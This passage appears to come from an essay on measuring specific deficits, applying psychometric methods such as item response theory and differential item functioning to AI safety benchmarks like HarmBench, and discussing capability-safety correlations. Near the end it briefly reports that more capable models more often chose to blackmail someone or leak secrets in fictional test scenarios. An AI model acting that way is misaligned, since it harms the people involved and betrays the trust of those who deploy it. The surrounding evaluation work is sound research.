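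Evidence of normal performance is less decisive. Yoon and colleagues report that patients are generally impaired at judging how fast something is moving but not at judging its direction, unless they have to combine information from several places. This pattern suggests a specific problem with speed, but a researcher still needs to know the direction task's discriminating power, because even a generally impaired group will look nearly normal on a task that separates people poorly.

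A link between a deficit and the course of the illness can be ambiguous too. Uhlhaas and Silverstein cite a study in which patients' perceptual organization returned towards normal over about three weeks of hospital treatment, as their disorganized symptoms improved. Recovering patients might have improved on almost any test. Stronger evidence for a specific deficit is that patients still perceive symmetrical patterns normally, and that groups with other psychotic disorders don't show the same problem with perceptual organization.

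In *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*, Strauss (2001) defended matching, arguing that it often remains necessary and that researchers can match tests while paying attention to what the tests measure. They might discard any item that no longer requires the process they are studying, even if keeping it would improve the statistical match. They could also check that the matched version of a test still correlates strongly with the original. With distractor tests, though, the features that make the tests comparable in difficulty may also make them differ in content, so more careful selection won't necessarily help.

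Whether researchers need matching depends on what their theory predicts. They don't need it if the theory predicts an advantage for the weaker group, as with the counted lines. But many theories predict only that the weaker group will fall further behind on one test than on another. Discriminating power could then explain the result even if the theory predicted it exactly, so Strauss has the better argument for those comparisons.

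### When the criticism does not apply

Some researchers thought that reviewers had begun to raise the generalized deficit too readily. Green, Horan and Sugar (2012), in *Has the Generalized Deficit Become the Generalized Criticism?*, agreed that it is important to consider, but complained that people often raise it where it doesn't apply.

The criticism applies only when a researcher infers a specific deficit from a larger gap on one test than on another. A researcher who reports only that patients recognize faces less well than other people doesn't need a matched control test, and neither does one who wants to know whether memory scores predict who will return to work. A safety team that refuses to release any model that helps with more than 1% of dangerous requests can also ignore the problem, unless it has to explain why a model failed.

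Gold and Dickinson agreed that the criticism is inappropriate in various circumstances. Green and colleagues had also noted that papers mentioned the problem less often, but Gold and Dickinson did not accept that the generalized deficit was disappearing. A decline in mentions is weak evidence of that, because researchers might stop discussing a problem without having solved it.

### Estimating the general part instead of matching it

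In a doctoral dissertation at Simon Fraser University, DeFreitas (2015) expressed the dispute between the Chapmans and their critics mathematically and concluded that a structural equation model consistent with the Chapmans' framework provides a valid basis for inferring a deficit. A structural equation model is a set of equations that relates test scores to abilities that cannot be observed directly. It allows the tests to differ in how strongly they depend on general ability, and estimates those differences instead of trying to eliminate them.

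Here is a simple model of this kind. Suppose that in a reference group, two control tests correlate with each other at 0.48, and the target correlates with them at 0.40 and 0.30. If general ability is the only thing the three tests share, each of these numbers is the product of two tests' correlations with g. The target's own correlation with g is then √(0.40 × 0.30 / 0.48), which is 0.5, and the controls' are 0.8 and 0.6. The group under study trails by 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations on the controls, so it must be one standard deviation behind on g. Its gap on the target is 0.9:

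| | Correlation with g | Gap | Gap expected from g | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger control | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weaker control | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The group has a specific deficit of 0.4 standard deviations on the target. A researcher who used only the stronger control would have compared gaps of 0.9 and 0.8 and found almost no specific deficit. Unequal reliability needs no separate correction here, because measurement error has already lowered each test's correlation with g.

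The method avoids rewriting the tests, but it needs at least two controls, because the correlation between the target and a single control isn't enough to estimate how strongly each depends on g. It also assumes that the controls are free of specific deficits and that the tests work the same way in both groups. If the controls share a deficit with each other, the model will attribute it to general weakness and underestimate the deficit on the target. Estimating the correlations also requires a large reference group, so the difficulty of finding enough independent AI models applies here too.

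*General and specific cognitive deficits in schizophrenia* (2008) had already applied this kind of model to 17 test scores from 148 patients and 157 healthy people. The model grouped the scores into six areas of cognition, with a general factor above all six. The general factor accounted for 63.6% of the diagnosis-related variance in performance. The illness also had small direct effects on verbal memory and processing speed, so patients were somewhat worse in those two areas than their general ability predicted.

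## Comparing models matched on ability

Evaluators can also leave both tests as they are and change which models they compare. Suppose model B scores 50% on a safety test. Evaluators can compare that score with the safety scores of other models that have the same general ability as B, rather than with a stronger model's. If those models also score about 50%, B has no specific deficit. If they score 70%, general weakness can't explain B's 20-point shortfall.

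Unequal discriminating power can't explain a gap between matched models either, because in the two-parameter formula, two models with the same ability have the same chance of passing any item, regardless of its difficulty or discriminating power. But it is hard to find models that really have the same ability.

### Fitting the curves

The data are a table with one row per model and one column per item, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Fitting software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this table most probable.

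If we knew the items' properties, estimating a model's ability would be simple. Suppose three items have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a model passes the first two and fails the third. If its ability were 0, the probability of this pattern would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 0.27. It would be 0.32 for an ability of 1 and 0.23 for an ability of 2. The probability is highest at about 0.8, so that is the best estimate of the model's ability. If we knew the abilities instead, we could find each item's curve in the same way.

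We don't know the models' abilities or the item curves at the start, so the software has to estimate both from the same table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over the abilities each model might have, assuming they follow a bell curve, and chooses the item curves that make the whole table most probable. The software then holds those curves fixed and estimates each model's ability.

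*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same pass rate can get different ability estimates if they fail items with different discriminations. Suppose a test has ten items with a discrimination of 2 and ten with a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. One model passes eight of the high-discrimination items and two of the low-discrimination items, and a second model does the reverse. Both score 50%, but their estimated abilities are about 0.45 and −0.45, so they would be matched on pass rate but not on estimated ability.

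### Where a test can separate models

The information in an item measures how much the answer tells us about ability. It is the square of the curve's slope, aP(1 − P), divided by the variance of the answer, P(1 − P):

information = a²P(1 − P)

Here is the information from two items, for models at different distances from the item's difficulty:

| Distance from the item's difficulty | a = 2 | a = 0.5 |
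| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 unit | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 3 units | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The steep item is 16 times as informative as the other for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. It is less informative than the other for a model three units away, because a model that far above almost certainly passes it and a model that far below almost certainly fails it.

A test's information is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that sum. For example, 25 of the steep items give a standard error of 0.2 for a model at their difficulty. For a model three units stronger, the standard error is about 2, so an evaluator could not use this test to match strong models on ability.

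*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) plots this total for several benchmarks alongside the range of abilities of the models tested, which shows whether each benchmark measures precisely within that range. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, most tasks separated mid-tier models very well, but none separated much weaker models particularly well.

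Safety benchmarks often have the opposite problem, since many models score near the top. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted curves to six such benchmarks. On one set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers took this as evidence that the method can separate models that look equally safe.

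Log-odds can distinguish models near the top of the range to some extent. A model that fails 43 of 1,000 items is clearly different from one that fails a single item. But the size of the difference is very uncertain, because one more failure would lower the better model's log-odds by about 0.7. I would not rely on these estimates to match models in that range.

### More than one ability

So far each model has had a single ability. Multidimensional item response models give it several, and each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the formula becomes:

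P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ × ability₁ + a₂ × ability₂ + d)))

The constant d is higher for easier items. If both discriminations are 1, a model with abilities of 2 and −2 has the same chance of passing as a model with abilities of 0 and 0, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognizing a person by face or by voice. Abilities can't always stand in for one another. A model that can't read a coded chemistry question won't answer it, even if its chemistry ability is high.

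In an exploratory model, any item can depend on any ability, and the software estimates the pattern from the results. In a confirmatory model, the researcher decides beforehand which items depend on which ability.

Adding abilities almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so researchers hold out some results and check how well each version predicts them. They often score the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the version's probability for the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. A log-loss of 0.29 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 75%.

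### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning if members of two groups who have the same ability have different chances of passing it. The earlier question "Did you play basketball at school?", used to estimate people's height, could show this. If fewer schools offer basketball in one country than in another, people there will say yes less often than equally tall people in the other country. The question would then show differential item functioning between the two countries even if their people had the same average height.

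A difference between the groups' average scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for differential item functioning. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) explain in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* that differential functioning points to a second ability besides the one used for matching. Whether to remove an item that functions differently depends on whether the test should measure that second ability.

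They also distinguish a uniform form, in which one group has the advantage at every level of ability, from a non-uniform form, in which one group does better among weak test-takers and the other among strong ones.

### The Mantel-Haenszel check

The standard check for the uniform form comes from biostatistics, where Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel introduced it in 1959. An evaluator sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the two groups only within each band. Here are invented results for two items and two developers, X and Y, with 32 models each:

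| Ability band | Item 1: X passes | Item 1: Y passes | Item 2: X passes | Item 2: Y passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| Middle | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| High | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 4 |
| All | 19 of 32 | 13 of 32 | 20 of 32 | 9 of 32 |

X's models do better on both items overall. On item 1, the two developers' models pass at the same rate within every ability band, so X is ahead only because more of its models are strong. On item 2, X's models have three times the odds of passing in every band, so the item favours them even after matching.

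The check combines the bands into a single odds ratio. If A and B are the numbers of X's models that pass and fail in a band, C and D are the same numbers for Y, and N is the band's total, then:

odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N)

This gives a ratio of 1 for item 1 and 3 for item 2. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, classifies a ratio above about 1.5 as a moderate difference and one above about 1.9 as a large difference. If one group passes an item half the time, equally able members of the other group pass it about 40% of the time at a ratio of 1.5 and about 35% of the time at a ratio of 1.9.

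A benchmark has many items, and some will show a large ratio by chance. To set a cutoff for their audit of HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues used the fitted curves to simulate 5,000 tables of results in which developers made no difference. They kept every model's group label and ran the same check on each table. They then recorded each table's most extreme result for any item and set the cutoff at the level that only 5% of the tables exceeded. If there were no real differences, the audit would have only about a 5% chance of flagging even one item.

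The simulation also accounts for ability differences within bands. In a wide band, models from the stronger group tend to have higher ability, so they will pass more often even on items that work identically for all models. The artificial models are banded the same way, so this advantage also raises the cutoff.

### The audit of HarmBench

In an audit published in October 2026, Stewart and colleagues examined whether HarmBench measures a single ability, which they call harmful refusal. They used results for 81 models on 398 of its items. Two language models had graded each response on a five-point scale, and a response counted as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. In the 199 standard items, the user asks directly for something harmful. The 99 contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items ask for protected text.

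The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest, repeating this with five different splits:

| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the true outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ability, two-parameter curves | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, Rasch curves | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a guessing parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten abilities, exploratory | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
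| Three abilities, one for each kind of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each area of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

For comparison, predicting a 67% chance of a pass for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63. Predictions are better with three abilities than with one, but using a separate ability for each of the seven areas of harm barely improves them.

The first row makes one ability look worse than it is. Rasch curves are two-parameter curves whose discriminations are all equal, so two-parameter curves should fit the training data at least as well as Rasch curves do. They fitted it much worse, by far more than the penalty for extra parameters could explain, which suggests that the fitting went wrong.

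A likely reason is that variational inference pushes two-parameter discriminations towards zero. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using the same software library and kind of estimation on about 100 models. The variational estimates had an average correlation of only 0.13 with those from another method.

The case against a single ability doesn't depend on that row. Moving from one ability to three lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263 with Rasch curves, which avoid errors in estimating separate discriminations because they all share one.

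Copyright items account for much of the difference. Estimated abilities on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, but ability on copyright items correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, and less on whether it judges the request harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one in all five splits, but the improvement was small, from 0.293 to 0.278.

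They then checked for differential item functioning between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and between 48 closed models and 33 open ones, whose weights are mostly available to download:

| Ability used for matching | Flagged items, OpenAI and Anthropic | Flagged items, closed and open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single HarmBench ability | 13 | 0 |
| Separate abilities for the three kinds of item | 1 | 0 |
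| Separate abilities for the seven areas of harm | 2 | 0 |

A second check, which used logistic regression instead of bands, flagged 17, 2 and 5 items for the two developers and none for closed and open models. Neither check tests for non-uniform differential functioning.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models passed similar shares of the items on average (86.6% and 88.9%), but 13 items still showed a difference between the two companies' models after matching on ability. No item showed such a difference between closed and open models, although closed models passed 77.6% of the items and open models only 50.7%. We would expect this 27-point gap if open models were generally weaker at refusing, in the same way on every item.

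The 13 flags are less certain than the drop to 1. The researchers don't say which one-ability fit they used for matching. If they used the faulty one, both the bands and the cutoff could be wrong.

### Matching on the wrong ability

A simple example shows how a single score can create such flags. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are standard requests and half are copyright requests, and two developers' models have the following pass rates:

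| | Standard | Copyright | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X's models | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Y's models | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An evaluator who matches on the total will treat these models as equals. X's models will then seem unusually good at many standard items and unusually bad at many copyright items. The evaluator might look for something odd about each flagged request, although the differences arise because the models have two abilities in different proportions. An evaluator who matches on the standard score instead compares X's models with others that also pass 90% of the standard items, and the differences on those items disappear.

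Matching on an ability that not all the items measure can therefore produce apparent specific differences, even if each item works the same way for both developers' models. The drop from 13 flags to 1 is what we would expect if this happened on HarmBench.

But narrower matching can also hide real differences. In the example, X's models are worse than Y's at withholding copyrighted text. An evaluator who matches on the copyright score compares X's models with others that also pass 50% of the copyright items, so no item stands out and the results don't show the deficit. Stewart and colleagues warn about this because they estimated their narrower abilities from the same items they were testing, so the estimates can already reflect a developer's weakness in a whole category. They do not conclude that the developers' models are alike.

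Someone who suspects a deficit in copyright as a whole would have to match the models on other items. Standard requests would be a poor choice because ability on them has a correlation of 0.451 with copyright ability and so accounts for only about a fifth of its variance. Models matched on standard requests could still differ widely on copyright for many reasons.

Some differences in the audit seem to have survived the narrower matching. Besides the strict cutoff, the researchers calculated a looser one for each item, which about 5% of items should exceed by chance. When models were matched on the three separate abilities, 50 of the 398 items exceeded the looser cutoff for OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

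Much larger samples show more clearly that differences can remain. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied five capability benchmarks, each with 1,823 to 5,000 models. They adjusted for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability, then measured which items still favoured particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen. To check the results, they repeated the analysis on two halves of the data, keeping all of each uploader's models in the same half.

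Of the fifth of items with the largest family differences in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. Two language models labelled the content of these items, but their labels showed no kind of content that reliably distinguished these items from the others.

These differences matter most when models are nearly tied. Zheng and Yang rescored each of five benchmarks using only the half of its items with the smallest differences between model families. On four of the benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the model pairs from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. Random halves of the same makeup reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

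Even with so many models, the researchers do not claim to have removed every difference in ability. An unusual result on an item might still reflect an ability that the fitted dimensions do not capture.

### Few models, many of them related

Psychologists developed these methods for exams with many people and relatively few questions. Federiakin (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that language models don't get tired, so a benchmark can have an enormous number of items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that models' abilities may be skewed or clustered, whereas standard fitting methods usually assume a bell curve. The HarmBench audit estimated each model's ability from up to 398 responses, but each item's difficulty and discrimination from no more than 81.

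Having few models affects the estimate of discrimination most. If ten models take an item and the five strongest pass while the five weakest fail, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate of the discrimination is infinite. With a thousand models, a few strong ones would probably fail and a few weak ones would pass, so the estimate would be finite.

This is why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to use a technique called regularization, adding assumptions, or priors, about which values were plausible. Without priors, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half of the models kept on average only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

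Information depends on the square of the discrimination, so these errors are magnified in estimates of a test's precision. If an item's true discrimination is 28% of the estimate, its information at its own difficulty is overstated about 13 times. At 68%, it is overstated about twice, which is still a large error when choosing items by their information. Priors can also be too strong, and Dhar and colleagues attribute the near-zero discriminations in their own fits to this.

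Difficulty is easier to estimate, but it is less clear how many models are needed. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that 12 models of widely varying size were enough for stable difficulty estimates, based on leaving out one model at a time. This test is lenient because any two of the reduced sets share at least ten models. It shows that no single model dominates the results, but another set of 12 models might give different estimates.

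Small groups also make differential functioning hard to detect. With 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, an item that about half of all models pass would probably need pass rates of something like 80% for one developer and 20% for the other before the difference stood out among 398 items. The audit could miss many smaller deficits in a developer's models.

Related models cause the opposite error. The 11 Anthropic models include two that appear twice, once with extended thinking and once without. If one version fails an item for a trivial reason, the other will often fail it too, and the shared failure will look like a trait of the developer's models. The simulated tables contain no such similarities between related models, so the cutoff may be too low. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may have inflated the number of flags under the single score.

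Related models can also make extra abilities seem more useful than they are. The audit hid individual responses at random, so when it predicted one model's answer to an item, a closely related model's answer to the same item was often still in the training data. Exploratory versions can use an extra dimension to capture what related models share. Hiding all the models from one developer at once would be a harder and fairer test.

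Fitted curves, like matched tests, can go out of date. Before using published curves to match newer models, evaluators should check that the curves still predict which items a sample of those models passes.

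## Removing general capability from safety scores

Few models may have the same general capability as model B, so evaluators often use every model they have results for. They estimate each model's general capability, work out how safety scores change with it, and use this to predict B's safety score. The residual is B's actual score minus the prediction. If the prediction is 62% and B scores 50%, the residual is −12 points, which might reflect a specific deficit.

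Evaluators can use the same calculation to check a benchmark. If capability predicts almost every model's score on a safety benchmark, the benchmark adds little to what capability tests already show.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this check on benchmarks from many areas of AI safety. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

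They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum is a model's capabilities score. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark scores.

For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' ranking with their ranking on the capabilities score. Here are some of the rank correlations, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

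| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting text designed to defeat a model's refusals | −0.28 |
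| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

If one component explains 70.8% of the variance in a set of benchmarks, a typical benchmark in the set correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to that, so they ranked these models much as an ordinary capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

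The result can depend on which half of a benchmark people report. Scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions, which don't contain enough information to settle the answer, had a correlation of −0.37 with general capability, compared with 0.77 for the disambiguated questions. Ren and colleagues criticized developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting scores on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric.

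How closely a safety score tracks general capability can also depend on the scoring rule. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time gets 0.24, while one that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time gets 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.20 for a rule that measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

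A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures only capability. A correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, so a model could still score far lower on ETHICS than its capability predicts. And if developers gave their larger, newer models more safety training, even a perfect measure of that training's effects would correlate with capability, and removing capability from the scores would remove real progress on safety.

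A low correlation with general capability does not show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues pointed out. A benchmark that graded models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero.

### A reasoning dimension and a safety dimension

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American AI research institute Ai2, looks for general capability in answers to individual questions instead of in benchmark totals. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 open-weight models on six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in total. Ai2 did not give the fitting software these categories. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety, and repeating it from scratch produced the same two.

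| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety dimension runs from safe to unsafe, so a strong negative correlation means a benchmark measures it well. The direction is arbitrary, because reversing a dimension and flipping the sign of every item's discrimination on it leaves the predictions unchanged.

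BBQ belongs with the reasoning tests, which agrees with what Desai and colleagues found from benchmark rankings. One of its questions describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. A model that mixes up the two men may answer incorrectly without any prejudice about age.

BBQ may still be useful for measuring bias despite the correlation of −0.06. Most of the ten safety benchmarks involve harmful or harmless requests, so the safety dimension mainly describes how models respond to those. Bias could be a third ability that two dimensions don't capture. Reasoning accounts for about 72% of the variance in BBQ scores, and some of the remaining 28% may well reflect bias.

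WMDP has a strong negative correlation with reasoning because models score higher on it when they know fewer dangerous facts, and stronger models know more. A developer who has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model can use the residual to check whether the model knows less than others of similar capability. But someone deciding whether to release a model needs the raw score, because a very capable model with a zero or even favourable residual may still know enough to help someone build a weapon.

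Questions within one benchmark can also belong to different dimensions. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts, which align with safety, and 250 harmless ones, which lean towards reasoning. HarmBench's copyright items lean towards reasoning too. Stewart and colleagues audited HarmBench and found that one dimension was too few, but they could not tell from their exploratory fits what the extra dimensions measured.

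The fitted model correctly predicted 79% of answers it had not seen, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumes each model does about as well on every question as on the whole benchmark. Ai2 cautions that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier and that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

### Three abilities in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only safety benchmarks. They estimated the abilities of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks, then looked for factors that could explain the correlations between these abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

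They call the first of the three factors refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (correlation 0.89). Scores on both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). The third, contextual harm, links AdvBench with a set of health questions and correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness. Some statistical criteria supported two factors and others three, so the researchers consider only the finding of at least two factors robust.

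None of the eight benchmarks is a capability test, so the analysis can't show how much of each factor reflects general capability. The truthfulness factor may partly reflect it, since TruthfulQA scores correlated closely with capability in the older models that Ren and colleagues studied.

The results show why evaluators should not estimate general capability from safety benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single dimension to all the items, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench loaded on it at 0.92 and 0.90, and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. The dimension therefore mainly reflected a tendency to refuse. An evaluator who mistook it for general capability and removed it from the scores would remove most of what HarmBench measures.

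### What safety scores predict beyond capability

If a safety benchmark measures something besides capability, its scores should help predict other behaviour even after adjusting for capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested this on benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. They ran up to 22 models and measured capability by averaging standardized scores on MMLU (exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

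They first rank the models on capability, a safety benchmark and some other outcome. They then predict each model's safety and outcome ranks from its capability rank. Finally, they check whether models that rank higher than predicted on safety also rank higher than predicted on the outcome.

Capability correlated with success at ordinary customer-service tasks at 0.60. After adjustment for capability, none of three safety benchmarks correlated detectably with success, and the largest correlation was 0.23 in absolute value. With about 20 models, though, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so weaker ones may exist.

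One adjusted correlation was large, at 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Models that did better than their MMLU and GPQA scores predicted on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, also tended to do better than predicted at refusing forbidden requests disguised by jailbreaks. This is evidence that the two tests share something beyond those scores. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation provides little evidence about other kinds of safety.

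The same study shows how misleading a small set of models can be. With seven models, AgentHarm seemed to trade off against R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. The correlation between AgentHarm and correctly recognizing safe records was −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction.

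More capable models were also more likely to choose to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding these acts. As with WMDP, release decisions should be based on the raw score, not the residual.

Very weak models cause a different problem. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five safety and bias benchmarks on 26 models with at most 4 billion parameters. On the safety benchmarks, a response earned 1 if it was safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if ambiguous or irrelevant. Under this rule, a model that answers every request with gibberish scores 50%, the same as a model that refuses half the requests and fully helps with the rest.

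Ambiguous labels were more common when the models' writing was less fluent or less related to the request. The ranking of models changed substantially when Shaik and colleagues treated these labels in other reasonable ways. Those choices would also change a weak model's residual, even with the same responses.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores flatten near 0% and 100%, so a straight line poorly describes how they depend on capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses the two-parameter formula instead. Each whole benchmark counts as a single item, and Epoch AI calls the benchmark's discrimination its slope.

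The software estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as their benchmarks overlap enough to link them. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

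Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Capability of the model | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that scores 140 on the index should trail GPT-5 by 20 points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI, even with no specific deficit on either. The index predicts both gaps from a single difference in general capability. Someone who compared only the raw gaps would mistake the larger one for a specific deficit on ARC-AGI, which is the error the Chapmans described.

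An evaluator could add a safety benchmark by keeping the models' capabilities fixed and estimating the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model's shortfall would then be how far its score falls below the resulting curve.

Some shortfalls seem to reflect what developers train for. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The paper calls this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things.

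A shortfall can also be ordinary scatter. The current method estimates how much scores vary around each benchmark's curve. If the standard deviation is 10 points for models predicted to score 50%, about one in six such models will fall short by at least 10 points.

The prediction may be too high because developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which inflates their models' index values, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Some scores come from outside sources that test models with different supporting software, so a low score may reflect the setup. If the target benchmark counts towards the index, a specific deficit on it also lowers the prediction. Suppose a model has only four equally weighted scores, and a deficit lowers one of them by the equivalent of 10 index points. The model's index value will fall by 2.5 points, so the shortfall will show only three quarters of the deficit.

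Large residuals are normal on benchmarks that depend little on general capability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, but the lowest was 0.46, which means the index accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rankings on that benchmark. Even the higher correlations are partly due to the wide range of release dates, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

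### How much of the variance is interaction

A single capability score is most useful if models differ mainly in overall strength. Hardy and colleagues measured this on the six capability benchmarks in *AI Cartography* by grouping models by architecture, by contributor (roughly, who submitted the model) and by deployment type, such as whether it had chat training. Adding up the variance shares they report gives:

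| Source of variance in scores | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 43.1% |
| Some kinds of model are better overall | 27.2% |
| Some kinds of model are better on particular benchmarks | 14.8% |
| Remaining differences and error | 15.0% |

The third row shows the interaction between benchmark and kind of model, which is a little over half as large as the overall differences between kinds. Combinations of a benchmark with only one characteristic account for 11.5 of the 14.8 points. Deployment type explains only 1.9% of the variance by itself but 4.9% in combination with the benchmark. How developers finish training a model therefore seems to affect its relative strengths more than its overall ability. This matters for safety because much safety training happens at this stage.

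The 14.8% is not the share of variance due to specific deficits. The analysis used raw scores, so unequal difficulty and slope will have produced some of the interaction. The figure also leaves out the peculiarities of individual models, which are in the last row, mixed with measurement error. The shares could be quite different for safety benchmarks, because all six of these tests measure capability.

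Even a good overall score can rank the best models badly. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's models by their estimated general factor, only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%.

### When the capability measure is imperfect

Suppose two groups of models differ by one standard deviation in general ability and in nothing else. The target test depends only on general ability, so the weaker group scores one standard deviation lower on it. An evaluator adjusts for ability using a capability measure with a reliability of 0.7 within each group.

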